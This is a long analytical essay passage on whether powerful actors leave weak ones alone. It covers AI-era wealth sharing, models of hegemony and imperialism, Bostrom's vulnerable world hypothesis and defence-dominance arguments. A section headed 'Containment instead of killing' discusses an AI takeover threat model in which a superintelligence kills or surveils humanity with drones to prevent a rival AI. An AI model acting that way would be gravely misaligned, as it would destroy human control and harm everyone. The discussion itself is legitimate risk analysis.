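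Suppose that two households earn equal wages and one of them owns 90% of their combined capital. Automation cuts the poorer household's share of their combined income from about 36% to 10%. If output grows by 30% a year, that household regains its old income in about five years and earns nearly four times as much after ten. If control of AI instead rises with the square of wealth, the poorer household's share falls to about 4%, and it takes eight years to regain its old income.

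Both results depend on very fast growth. In the basic version, if AI replaced the workers but output kept growing at 1.8% a year, the model's rate for the present, the poorer household would need about 70 years to recover. A household with no capital would get nothing, however fast the economy grew, unless someone shared with it. Alexander accepts that people whose jobs disappear first may have a very bad time before the growth arrives, and that there might be many of them.

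His arithmetic also assumes that property and taxes survive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists the conditions behind a similar argument by other writers. People, not AI systems, must own most of the capital and stay in control of their decisions. Everyone must respect property claims of any size, and a working government must be able to tax the owners. *On Owning Galaxies*, partly a reply to Alexander, argues that only a lack of imagination could lead anyone to expect that company shares will one day buy galaxies.

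Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated the same assumption. One argued that if the present political order survives, citizens can vote themselves an income, and if it doesn't, they have little reason to expect anyone to respect their shares. Another asked why citizens would vote for this in the future when they don't do so now. A third answered that taxing billionaires does not yet raise enough to be worth it. This reader estimated that more than tripling the income tax rate of Americans worth over $100 million would cover about 0.8% of federal spending, and was sure that the government would raise the rate if a slight increase could double its revenue.

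Some owners have promised to give without waiting for a tax. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which Forbes put at about $3.7 billion each. The pledge comes to roughly $21 billion, or $2.60 for every person alive. That share would be $260 if the founders' fortunes grew a hundredfold and $2.6 million if they grew a millionfold. The pledge could therefore make everyone rich only in the more extreme of Alexander's two cases, unless the founders' fortunes grew much faster than the economy.

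Several readers argued that one generous billionaire would be enough. If there are 20 owners, each with an independent 10% chance of being that generous, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them is. If a coup leaves only one owner, the chance falls to 10%.

But another reader imagined two billionaires interested in a white rhino, one who wants to protect it and one who wants its horn. If each of the 20 owners also had a 10% chance of wanting to take what the others had given away, the chance of at least one such owner would also be 88%. Having many owners makes both a generous owner and a predatory one more likely, and the others would have to be willing and able to stop the predatory one.

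### Why one owner may give less than a million

A single ruler may also give less than a large public with the same values, as in Forethought's example of the ruler who spent almost everything on simulated copies. Forethought calls the shared goods that go unfunded in this way "moral public goods", and reducing poverty in distant countries is one of them.

Forethought gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy and value a galaxy used for private projects a thousand times as much as one used for something everybody values. The table extends the example to smaller groups that share the same million galaxies. A galaxy used for the shared good is worth 1 to every owner, no matter who gave it up.

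| Number of owners | Galaxies owned by each | Value to each owner if all spend privately | Value to each owner if all fund the shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a million owners agree to fund the shared good, each does a thousand times better than without the agreement. With a thousand owners, the agreement makes no difference, and with fewer, they would rather keep their galaxies. The million owners are no kinder than the single ruler, but each benefits from the agreement because all the others match each owner's contribution.

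The agreement has to be binding. If one of the million owners spent his galaxy on himself while the others paid, he would get 1,000 from his own galaxy and 999,999 from theirs, slightly more than the 1,000,000 he would get by contributing. If everyone did this, each would get only 1,000. Taxes prevent this. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts work as well, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they had no reason to pay for it.

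Alexander's tiny share might depend on who still has power when the wealth arrives. If the public can still vote and collect taxes, even weak concern for the poor could lead to a great deal of help. If a few people have taken over, they might give nothing out of the same weak concern, unless their private wants run out or a decent life for everybody is cheap enough that they would fund it. Forethought thinks a lone ruler might still contribute if he believed that countless similar minds elsewhere in the universe would make the same choice, since he would then see his own contribution as a sign of theirs.

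Voters must also care about the people who need help. Drago and Laine expect that states would struggle to pay a basic income to non-citizens, and that rich countries would have much less reason to admit immigrants once they no longer needed workers. A poor country without AI companies would then have to rely on the concern of foreign voters, who would gain nothing from helping it and might hardly think about it.

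### Rich people without a say

The two sides disagree partly because Alexander asks whether ordinary people would be poor, while Drago, Laine and Hadshar ask whether ordinary people would have any influence. If the tripled output in Hadshar's story were divided among households as it is today, the average American in 2035 would be about three times as rich, but Apex's executives would still make the important decisions. Drago and Laine's best case is a world like a much richer Norway, where everyone has a great standard of living but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

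Alexander grants that coups, gradual disempowerment and rule by a tiny number of people are serious concerns, but he sees them as threats to democracy, freedom and equality more than to anyone's income. Both sides could therefore be describing the same future, in which people live comfortably but have no power to protect that comfort.

They do disagree about whether the comfort would last. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that people can now refuse to work if the pay is too low. Without that option, their incomes would depend entirely on politics and law, and a government could halve the payments of anyone whose opinions it disliked. Drago and Laine make the same point about abundance. They accept that it would soften the effects of inequality and lost power, but they see no natural limit to greed or competition and distrust any arrangement in which most people have no power.

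Anyone who lost this kind of power might not get it back. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes every large reduction to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. An army of machines would make a revolution much harder to win.

It is important to settle the terms on which the powerful will serve everyone else while governments still need income tax and companies still need staff. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive, and later AI that answers to individual users, so that ordinary people keep some bargaining power. But a personal AI would do only as much work as its owner's computing power allowed, and someone with a million times as many chips could still outbid whole towns of such people in any market or outvote them at any shareholders' meeting.

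Early promises can also weaken as the potential profits grow. OpenAI's founders designed the company so that, if its AI came to make up most of the economy, profits above a set limit would go to the rest of the world. By April 2025, Drago and Laine noted, OpenAI was already changing its structure to remove that limit, while it still needed employees, customers and the goodwill of governments.

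## Rivals and threats as reasons not to leave others alone

A strong actor that would lose little by leaving a weak one alone, and cares enough about it to want to, may still interfere out of fear. It may fear that a rival will take whatever it leaves alone, or that the weak actor will become dangerous. India's governing party appealed to the first fear when it promoted the Great Nicobar project as a way to crush China.

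A rival can lead a strong actor to stop leaving a weak one alone, even if the strong actor cares about the weak one as much as before. Suppose that by taking a weak actor's land, a strong one would gain 20 and lose 60, and that it counts the harm to the weak one as a further loss of 50. The total is -90, so it leaves the land alone. But if a rival would otherwise seize the land and use it to do the strong actor 100 of damage, taking the land first is worth 120. The harm to the weak actor no longer affects the decision, because the rival would do the same harm anyway. The gain of 120 exceeds the remaining loss of 60, so the strong actor takes the land. It may also believe, perhaps correctly, that it will treat the weak actor less harshly than the rival would.

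### One aggressor among many neighbours

Schmookler's *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984) turned this problem into a theory of how civilisation developed. Bands of hunter-gatherers stayed small because they lived on the food nature provided. Farming removed that limit, so a society could grow until it met its neighbours. It could then stop and let scarcity kill some of its people, or take its neighbours' land. No higher authority existed to prevent societies from taking land, so sooner or later some of them did.

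Schmookler argues that "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power". He asks the reader to imagine a group of tribes within reach of one another, all peaceful except one. The aggressor destroys the first tribe it attacks and takes its land. It conquers a second and forces it to serve. A third flees to a remote place that nobody else wants. A fourth defends itself successfully, but only by copying the aggressor's weapons and organisation. In every case the aggressor's way of life spreads, even to the tribe that fought it off.

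The argument holds even if most people are peaceful, because one aggressive tribe can threaten the rest. If each of 50 tribes has only a 2% chance of turning aggressive in a given generation, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will.

Schmookler's parable relies on populations growing until they run short of food, but birth rates have fallen in nearly every rich country. A rich society does not need conquest to avoid hunger, though ambition and fear remain as motives. The third tribe's refuge, however, looks less secure now than when he wrote. Remote land is safe only as long as nobody has a use for it, and progress keeps creating uses, as it did for Galathea Bay.

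The tribes could also form an alliance, which is not among Schmookler's four outcomes. He would probably count it as a kind of imitation, since an alliance has to organise for war too. But a purely defensive alliance is much better for a weak tribe than being conquered, and whether such alliances last matters a good deal for the rest of the argument.

### Why one state usually ends up on top

The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica wanted to know which kinds of society survive when land changes hands by force. In the simple version of their model, Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, divide a region into equal units of land and give them to two societies. Each society produces a fixed amount of military power from each unit it holds, and at most one unit changes hands at a time. Outsiders, who live safely behind seas or mountains,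 harass both sides equally. A society's chance of losing land depends on its force ratio:

force ratio = (outsiders' power + own power) / (outsiders' power + opponent's power)

When the ratio is below some threshold, the society has a substantial chance of losing a unit. Above that threshold, the chance falls steeply as the ratio rises, but never reaches zero.

While both societies hold land, neither is safe, and the border moves back and forth until one of them holds all the land. The winner then faces only the outsiders, so its force ratio rises sharply and the border stops moving. Levine and Modica call this hegemony, and it prevails in the long run because it is much harder to leave than to enter.

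The table applies their formula to invented figures. The region has ten units of land, from each of which one society gets 1.2 units of power and the other gets 1. The threshold is a ratio of six, and each point above it halves the chance of losing land.

| Outsiders' power | Time the stronger society holds everything | Time the weaker society holds everything | Time the land is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
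| 1 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 2 | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 82% |

When outsiders are weak, a society with a fifth more power is in charge four times as long. In this version, the stronger society has no advantage during the war, but it keeps what it wins for longer. Outsiders with a quarter of the power that the stronger society could draw from the whole region are enough to prevent any lasting winner.

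Levine and Modica report that a single state ruled China for about 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, Egypt for 87% of 1,617 years, and Persia for 84% of 1,201 years. India and, since the fall of Rome, continental Europe are exceptions, which they attribute to the relative strength of outsiders. England had about 8% of the continent's population and Central Asia about 5% of India's, while Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's.

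The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The Mongols conquered all of China with that tiny population, so population is a poor measure of outsiders' strength. The choice of regions also helps the theory, because people tend to think of a territory as one region when one state has ruled it for a long time.

The model's second result concerns people inside the winning state. In Levine and Modica's image, officials would rather spend taxes on jewellery than on swords, but they need swords to collect the taxes. How many they need depends on how far courts and other institutions restrain them. The next table uses the model's equations and scores officials' freedom from these restraints from 0, where they cannot collect any tax, to 1, where nothing restrains them. All other values are again invented.

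| Officials' freedom to tax | Tax rate | State's power per unit of land | Output per unit of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.056 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 0.075 | 0.63 |

Well-restrained officials would collect so little that a large army is not worth paying for, while officials without any restraint can rob people with a small one. A state is therefore most powerful when its officials are partly restrained. Conflict favours such states, even though their people would be better off with well-restrained officials. Rivalry among the strong then harms both weak neighbours, who lose their land, and ordinary people in the winning state.

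### Outsiders who back the losing side

*Intervention and Peace* (Levine and Modica 2017) models outsiders who support whichever side is losing once its land falls below a certain level, rather than harassing both sides equally. Britain did this on the continent for centuries, changing sides to prevent any one power from dominating. The weaker states survived because a strong one had a selfish reason to preserve them.

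The outcome depends on when help reaches the losing side. If it comes too late, the stronger side wins anyway and peace follows on the winner's terms. If it comes a little earlier, the loser keeps a small territory but cannot advance. Levine and Modica call this a hot peace, with skirmishes along a border that hardly moves. They give American support for the Northern Alliance in Afghanistan before September 2001 as an example.

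Help that comes earlier still, when the two sides are closer in strength, makes things much worse. The side that gets help can counterattack while its protectors shield it, and may advance until other outsiders rescue its opponent. The Vietnam War went back and forth like this for nearly twenty years. If outsiders step in as soon as either side gains any advantage, the border becomes stable again, as it did between Israel and Egypt after the United States began supporting both armies.

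A hot peace can kill more people than a quick conquest. Levine and Modica estimate that the Sri Lankan civil war, which they class as a hot peace, killed about 20 people per 100,000 each year for 26 years, a total of 520 per 100,000. The fighting that followed the British withdrawal from India and Pakistan killed about 250 per 100,000 in one year. The Syrian civil war, which they class as a prolonged war, killed 380 per 100,000 every year. They conclude that protecting the weak partly conflicts with keeping the peace. Their figures include civilians killed in the fighting but not what a conquered people suffers afterwards, so the comparison is biased towards letting the strong win.

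All of this depends on the outsiders being out of reach. If the contest covers the whole world, there are no outsiders, and the model predicts a single winner. Nuclear weapons may protect several states as an ocean would. One of the main disagreements among people who write about advanced AI is whether that protection would survive much better technology.

### Whether kindness is a handicap

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered this question for the far future in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He separates two problems that people often treat as one. The first is the arms race, in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement would help both. He is optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

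The harder problem arises when one side's goals give it an advantage. Carlsmith imagines an actor he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would refuse to do that and might fall behind. An agreement to slow down wouldn't help, because the locust likes the race. This is a counterexample to what Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. Many people assume that good values are no handicap, because a kind actor can copy a ruthless one's strategy and behave differently only when it spends what it has won.

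Carlsmith also lists more ordinary handicaps. A good actor may refuse to lie or cheat, or may stop to think about whether its strategy causes suffering. It may also have to protect frail human beings, whom its rivals can ignore. Leaving the weak alone is a similar handicap.

How much the handicap matters depends on whether it compounds. If protecting the weak takes a fixed amount of land or money, a growing power will soon hardly notice. If it slows growth, the loss builds up, though perhaps slowly. A power that grows at 5% a year will be only 10% ahead of one that grows at 4.9% after a century, but 2.6 times as large after a thousand years. Kindness would therefore be a small disadvantage in a short contest between unequal rivals, but could be a severe one in a long or very close contest.

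Beren Millidge, who gave the keynote at a December 2025 workshop on the world after human-level AI, thinks kindness comes from competition. Plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, but no single species has replaced all the others, because other species specialise against any that becomes very common. Among animals that can cooperate, a group that works together defeats individuals who fight alone. Millidge thinks affection, anger at cheats, and ideas such as justice and honour developed because they hold such groups together. Similar habits might be useful in societies of AI systems.

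But Millidge's first condition for this is that the parties have roughly equal power. Coalitions can restrain an actor that is stronger than any one of the others, but not one that is stronger than all of them together. Humans who were far weaker than the machines would add little to a coalition, so it would have little reason to include them. One of Millidge's readers compared the result to a world of corporations that have reputations and keep agreements with one another, but said nobody would value such a world if there were no people in it. Millidge's argument therefore gives more reason to expect peace among the strong than protection for the weak.

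Millidge also has his own explanation for why empires stop growing. A pharaoh who wanted more land had to send a general, who might seize the throne, and then appoint officials, who might keep the taxes. An AI system could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If he is right, AI would remove the main limit on the size of empires and strengthen the tendency toward a single winner that Levine and Modica describe.

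Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop anyone creating locusts. He finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. A power that acted on this conclusion would have to watch everyone else for signs of dangerous growth, and could not leave even a small society entirely alone.

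### When the weak can harm the strong

For most of history a strong state could ignore a very weak one because the weak one could not hurt it much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if progress changed that. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Other peoples may also be victims, and he notes that European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

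Building an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which it required only glass, metal and a battery. Nobody could have kept the method secret for long or removed those materials from the world. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city out of hatred, for extortion, or to see what happened. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

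The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could release a deadly enough disease, a single success would kill billions.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a halving of world output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

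Concern for people in general gives someone who accepts the hypothesis a reason to interfere with weak societies, even without greed. Suppose the strong states have made attacks impossible on their own territory, and are deciding whether to police an independent community of 300 people with modern laboratories. If one person in a hundred million would succeed in an attack in any given year, and the attack would kill half of humanity, the community adds a risk of three in a million a year, or 12,000 expected deaths a year, forty times its population. A strong actor that valued every life equally would feel obliged to interfere. The community might also attract anyone who wanted to escape the police elsewhere.

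This reasoning doesn't apply to the Sentinelese, who have no laboratories. It would apply if they acquired modern technology, so a frightened power might have a motive to keep the weak from advancing as well as to watch them.

### Containment instead of killing

Soares has raised the same worry about machines. Humans left alone after an AI takeover could build a second superintelligence, and the first one might kill them to prevent it. It could have reason to do this even if it were sure it would defeat the second machine, as long as it expected that machine to be more trouble than killing everyone, which might take it less than a day.

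Shulman answered that guarding humans would take a negligible part of an advanced AI's resources, and the arithmetic supports him. The AI could assign ten small drones to each of eight billion people, to watch them and stop anything dangerous, and build controls into every computer and robot. If each drone used 100 watts, together they would use eight terawatts, about two parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output. People could otherwise go about their lives, and might be very rich.

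The first machine would have far more computing power than anything people could build on Earth in secret, and would keep improving its guard. So it seems a weak objection that, over an extremely long time, some genius might work out in his head how to build an AI and find a place to run it that the drones didn't watch.

Even if containing people takes few resources, killing them might take fewer, and an indifferent machine would choose whichever took less. Easy containment therefore saves people only if the machine cares about them at least a little or has some other reason to want them alive. If it does, fear of a rival machine adds very little to the case for killing them, so Soares's point mainly strengthens the argument about indifferent machines.

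Human governments face a similar choice when they deal with dangerous individuals or societies, and progress is making surveillance cheaper for them too. Bostrom thinks that general protection against his first kind of black ball would take constant surveillance of everyone in the world. He reasons that even people who distrust surveillance would accept a large increase if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

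Mistakes would still do harm even if surveillance became cheaper. If 80 people in the world would attempt an attack in a given year, a system that wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 would flag 800,000 innocent people. Governments would have to investigate them all and might do so harshly, which could turn some of them into the enemies the governments were looking for. A government that could stop nearly any secret act could also stop a conspiracy against tyranny, which would make it easier for a few people to keep power.

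A people guarded perfectly and politely might keep its land, customs and comforts, but somebody else would decide what it could learn and build. That is not leaving it alone in the sense used here. Whether it counts as domination is a separate question.

### Agreements and better defences

Strong actors would have less reason to seize or police weak neighbours if attacks rarely succeeded. Drexler expects that advanced AI could bring this about. In May 2025 he argued in his essay series *AI Prospects* that uncertainty about military AI makes a race a bad bet. Later that month he explained how to get out of one in *Coercive Cooperation*.

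The essay gives two great powers a choice between seeking secure defences and seeking domination. If both choose defence, each gets a payoff of 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each may gain or lose 100. The gap between 95 and 100 is small because Drexler thinks abundance leaves a conqueror little more to gain. He believes leaders race for domination because they wrongly think secure defence is impossible.

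That diagnosis is incomplete on his own figures. A power that expected its rival to settle for defence would still get 100 instead of 95 by seeking domination. The defences therefore have to make a bid for domination risky, though they needn't be perfect. If a failed attempt is worth -100 to the attacker, any chance of failure above 2.5% makes 95 the better choice. This strongly supports Drexler's view, but only if the prize for domination really is so small. He admits that the figures may undervalue the joy of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land.

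Drexler proposes that a government that understands this should put pressure on one that doesn't. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, he prefers warnings to threats. A warning describes what will happen anyway, such as a race that could destroy both countries, rather than promising a punishment. This pressure works only if the other side comes to share the analysis, but many officials have built their careers on beating rivals. He therefore wants to redirect military spending toward defence and inspection, so that arms makers and intelligence agencies keep their work.

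The essay is about rivals of similar strength. The same reasoning could apply to a weak party, which would need only to make a strong one lose more than it gained by interfering. If the strong party stood to gain 100, defences that raised its losses from 30 to 120 would deter it even if it did not care about the weak party. But Drexler's defences require an enormous capacity to design and manufacture weapons, which a weak party lacks. A strong party would have to supply them, and could keep a way to switch them off.

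Agreements between strong parties can also harm weak ones, who may have no say in them. Rivals can avoid a war by dividing a weaker country between them, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland. An agreement to limit an AI race might include a promise to stop anyone else from joining the race. That could make the world safer but reduce the independence of every country outside the agreement.

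### Whether attack or defence gains more

Each of these arguments depends on whether progress helps attack or defence more. If it helps defence more, a power can ignore a hostile village and let a rival have a distant island, and it may find a small neighbour too troublesome to conquer. If progress helps attack more, the power has reason to strike its rivals first, watch the village and occupy the island.

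The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states are safest when defence has the advantage and when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler thinks AI could bring about both conditions. There is little historical precedent for weapons giving defence the advantage, at least on land. Levine and Modica found it hard to think of cases in which weapons, rather than mountains or seas, made invasion impractical, and suggested only the long standoff between Rome and Persia.

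Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each strike back after a surprise attack, largely because neither could find the other's submarines. They could not defend their cities, but they had little to gain by striking first. Bostrom points out that this could easily have been different. If there had been a good way to track submarines, whoever struck first might have survived almost unharmed, and fear of the other side's attack could have been enough to start a war.

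He makes a related point about the profits of war. Some scholars think conquest is less profitable than it used to be, because the wealth of a modern economy is hard to seize, and that this has helped keep the peace. Automated factories or new energy technology could make land and raw materials valuable again. Progress would then increase the gain from attack even if it didn't make attacking easier.

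Writers in 2025 made conflicting judgements about where much better technology would lead. Carlsmith was struck by how many people confidently told him that war in space would favour the defender, and he was less confident. One of his readers put the chance of that at about 80%, and guessed that letting locusts run free would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. The same reader worried that someone with very few resources might one day destroy everything by triggering vacuum collapse, a speculative physical process that would spread through space. Good defences around each territory would then be useless, and every actor, however weak, would need watching. Millidge trusted coalitions more than fortifications, but coalitions work only while no single actor can defeat the rest.

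Defences can also affect the weak in opposite ways. Vaccines that doctors could make within days, or air filters in every building, would protect a country without anyone needing to know what its neighbours were doing. Drexler's own example relies on surveillance. If nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it started, he writes, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. He acknowledges that this much power to intervene suggests "dystopian prospects". This defence could keep everybody alive, but only as long as every laboratory in every country was monitored.

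## Conquest and empire as strong states grew richer

Economic growth went along with conquest for a long time before it went along with withdrawal. Britain's empire grew throughout the century in which Britain industrialised, and reached its greatest extent only after the First World War. In 1945 about 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in colonies and other dependent territories. Fewer than two million do now, and the countries that gave those territories up are far richer than when they took them. Taken alone, this decline looks like good evidence that the powerful loosen their grip as they advance.

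A state can also give up its colonies without leaving weaker states alone. Corneo (2024), in *Economic Growth and Imperialism*, defines imperialism as a militarily dominant state's policy of using its might to extract tribute from weaker states, which may be formally independent. The tribute can be slaves, gold, land or a trade monopoly. One of his examples is the 1954 coup in Guatemala, which the United States backed and which produced the kind of government that the United Fruit Company wanted. He also cites research showing that CIA interventions during the Cold War enlarged the market for American products, and that shares in the companies most likely to benefit rose when the US government authorised a coup.

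### Why conquest stopped paying

Economic explanations of colonial empires usually start with technology. Ships with cannon, and later steamboats, quinine and machine guns, let a few countries defeat distant peoples with small forces. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed some 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 men. When victory took so little effort, even moderately valuable land was worth seizing.

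This advantage wore off. Native Americans in New England learned to avoid the pitched battles they always lost, and the colonists could beat them only by copying their guerrilla methods. Modern rifles eventually reached most of the peoples whom Europeans ruled. Growth also raised wages in the ruling country, so a garrison took men away from more productive work. Conquest also came to add less wealth, because most wealth in a farming society comes from land, while in an industrial one it comes mostly from skills, machines and organisation, to which another province adds little. Manufacturers that can buy copper and rubber on an open market don't need their government to own the mines and plantations.

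In the earlier accounting, *C* rose and *G* fell, and the weight *k* that rulers gave to the people they ruled need not have changed. Moral arguments against empire may have helped end it, but they were already centuries old. In the sixteenth century, Spain's encomienda system promised indigenous Americans the protection of the Church while leaving settlers largely free to exploit them.

The order in which European states withdrew fits this explanation only roughly. Portugal, the poorest colonial power in western Europe, held on longest, fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau until 1974. But France was much richer than Portugal and still fought for Algeria until 1962. Britain left India in 1947 after decades of mass protest and an exhausting world war, so its wealth was at most one of several reasons.

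Oil is a bigger problem for the explanation, because a conqueror can pump it without the skills or goodwill of the local population, and many of the states that have it are weak. Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, ask why powerful countries no longer seize such wealth. They argue that a more productive country gives up more output for each worker and machine it diverts to war, but needs fewer of them to win.

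Suppose that conquering an oil field worth $30 billion would take a million workers for a year, and that each could otherwise produce $10,000. The conquest costs $10 billion in lost output, so it is profitable. If civilian productivity rises tenfold while military productivity only doubles, the conquest takes half as many workers, but each could otherwise produce $100,000. It now costs $50 billion and is no longer profitable. If military productivity instead rises twentyfold, the conquest takes only 50,000 workers and costs $5 billion, so it is more profitable than it was at the start.

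The result therefore depends on whether a country gets better at producing things faster than it gets better at fighting. Coe and Markowitz document that since at least 1950, investment in innovation has gone mostly to civilian purposes. Using the costs of comparable wars, they estimate how profitable it would be for Iraq and for the United States to conquer the Persian Gulf's oil and gas reserves. They find both effects at work, but the higher productivity of the United States reduces its profit overall, by enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's highly productive states. This fits Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 and the war in 1991, when the United States drove Iraq out and did not keep the oil fields.

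AI might upset this balance, because the same systems could design consumer goods, run factories and command drones. Armies might then improve as fast as the rest of the economy, or faster. Occupation accounted for much of the expense of recent wars, such as the American war in Iraq, and automated policing and surveillance could make it less expensive.

Some political scientists argue that, even before AI, modernisation had not made conquest unprofitable for a sufficiently ruthless conqueror. They think modern economies may be more tempting targets than poor ones because they produce more beyond what people need to live. Germany extracted more than a third of France's national income at the height of its occupation during the Second World War. But it did this for only four years, mostly by taking what France already produced. A workforce that invents software or medicines is also harder to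 coerce than one that digs coal.

### Lives weighed against tribute

Corneo leaves out money costs and counts only the dominant state's dead, which greatly changes the effect of growth. In the earlier example, an indifferent actor with logarithmic utility that became ten times richer still interfered, because growth shrank the gain and the cost of interfering in the same proportion. But if interfering also kills some of the actor's own people, growth does not shrink that loss.

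His model has one strong state and many weak ones. In each period, something worth taking appears in one of the weak states, and the strong state either demands it or ignores it. When the strong state makes a demand, a leader he calls "sane" pays, while a "mad" one fights. The strong state usually wins the war with negligible losses and takes the tribute anyway. Occasionally it loses, in which case it gets nothing and a small fraction of its people die. Income and tribute grow at the same steady rate, and the strong state cares only about the welfare of its own people.

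Let *c* be consumption per person, *T* the tribute per person, *q* the chance that demanding tribute leads to a lost war, and *m* the fraction of the population that dies if that happens. If *U* is the utility of being alive with a given level of consumption, and death has a utility of zero, the strong state demands tribute when

(1 − *q*)*U*(*c* + *T*) + *q*(1 − *m*)*U*(*c*) > *U*(*c*)

The left side is the average result of demanding tribute, and the right side is the certain result of staying at home. When the tribute is small compared with consumption, demanding it is worthwhile roughly when its share of consumption exceeds the risk of death multiplied by the value of a life, measured in periods of consumption. Growth leaves the tribute's share and the risk unchanged. But if people have the usual diminishing returns to consumption, the value of a life rises faster than consumption, because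 rich people gain little from extra spending and still lose everything by dying. At some point the strong state stops demanding tribute, and it stops sooner if it grows faster.

To illustrate how long this could take, suppose that consumption starts at 1, that tribute adds 10% to it, and that war kills an average of one person in 100,000 each year. The strong state's people have a risk aversion of 2, and their utility of being alive is 2 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. At the start, the tribute adds 0.09 to each person's utility and the risk of death takes away 0.00001. When people are a hundred times richer, the tribute adds 0.0009 and the risk takes away 0.00002. The two become equal when consumption is about 4,500 times its starting level, which takes roughly 425 years at 2% annual growth.

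At that point, the state is weighing one expected death against a tenth of a year's consumption for each of 100,000 people. Allowing for diminishing returns, the tribute is worth about 9,100 years of one person's consumption, so the state stops once it values a life at more than that. The example starts with a life worth only one year's consumption, which is very low. US government agencies value a statistical life at more than $10 million, around 200 times what an average American consumes in a year. The next table gives the waiting time for both starting values and several levels of risk aversion, with everything else unchanged.

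| Risk aversion | Years until peace, if a life is first worth 1 year's consumption | Years until peace, if a life is first worth 200 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | about 480,000 | about 470,000 |
| 1.4 | about 1,000 | about 480 |
| 2 | about 425 | about 190 |
| 3 | about 220 | about 95 |

Corneo points out that with logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1), the strong state eventually stops, but only after a period longer than our species has existed. If risk aversion is below 1, it never stops. Corneo thinks values above 1 are more realistic, citing research on asset prices and on how people spread their spending over time. Even so, a weak state that relied on this effect could wait centuries for relief.

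He also tests whether other forces could keep the empire going. Tribute might grow faster than the strong state's own economy, perhaps because of new mineral discoveries. This would only delay the empire's end, because the utility people get from consumption has an upper limit. In the example with a risk aversion of 2, even infinite tribute would postpone peace only from about 425 years to about 550. The strong state's people might also care about being richer than foreigners. If they lost half of their satisfaction from growth because foreigners were growing just as fast, peace would still come, but after about 850 years, twice as long.

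The model has only one great power, or several that have agreed to leave one another's victims alone. It does not cover a strong state that holds on to a weak one for fear that a rival will take it, the problem behind Levine and Modica's account of how one state comes to dominate a region. Corneo speculates that the value of life might matter among rivals too, in which case a great power could make its rival less willing to fight by helping it grow rich.

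### Wars in which the strong lose nobody

Better defences could reduce the strong state's deaths, the one cost that leads it to give up its empire. Corneo divides these deaths into those that progress can gradually prevent and those that nothing can prevent, such as deaths from suicidal terrorist attacks. If any of the second kind remain, the strong state still eventually gives up its empire, but later than it would without better defences.

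As people grow richer, the extra utility from tribute shrinks toward zero. If progress can eventually prevent every death, the expected loss of life does too. Corneo shows that the empire still ends if deaths fall more slowly than (γ − 1)*g* a year, where γ is risk aversion and *g* is the growth rate. In the example, this limit is 2%. If deaths fell by 1% a year, peace would come after about 860 years instead of 425. If they fell by 3% a year, peace would never come, because the losses from war would shrink faster than the gains.

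With logarithmic utility, the limit is zero, so any steady decline in deaths would make the empire permanent.

Corneo considers a future without any casualties "rather implausible" and does not discuss AI or robots. But under his condition, automated forces would undo his result if they cut a strong state's deaths faster than the value of tribute falls. An army of drones and robots could cut those deaths by nine tenths in twenty years, or about 11% a year, which is far faster than the value of tribute falls at ordinary growth rates. At Omdurman, one side could kill without much risk to itself, but that advantage lasted only until the weapons spread. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a related argument about robot soldiers, but it concerns a leader seizing power at home.

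AI could also speed up growth, which would have the opposite effect. If an automated economy grew by 30% a year, the state in the example would reach the point of giving up its empire in about 32 years. At that rate of growth, deaths would have to fall by more than 23% a year to keep the empire going. That might still happen if a government could replace most of its soldiers within a decade.

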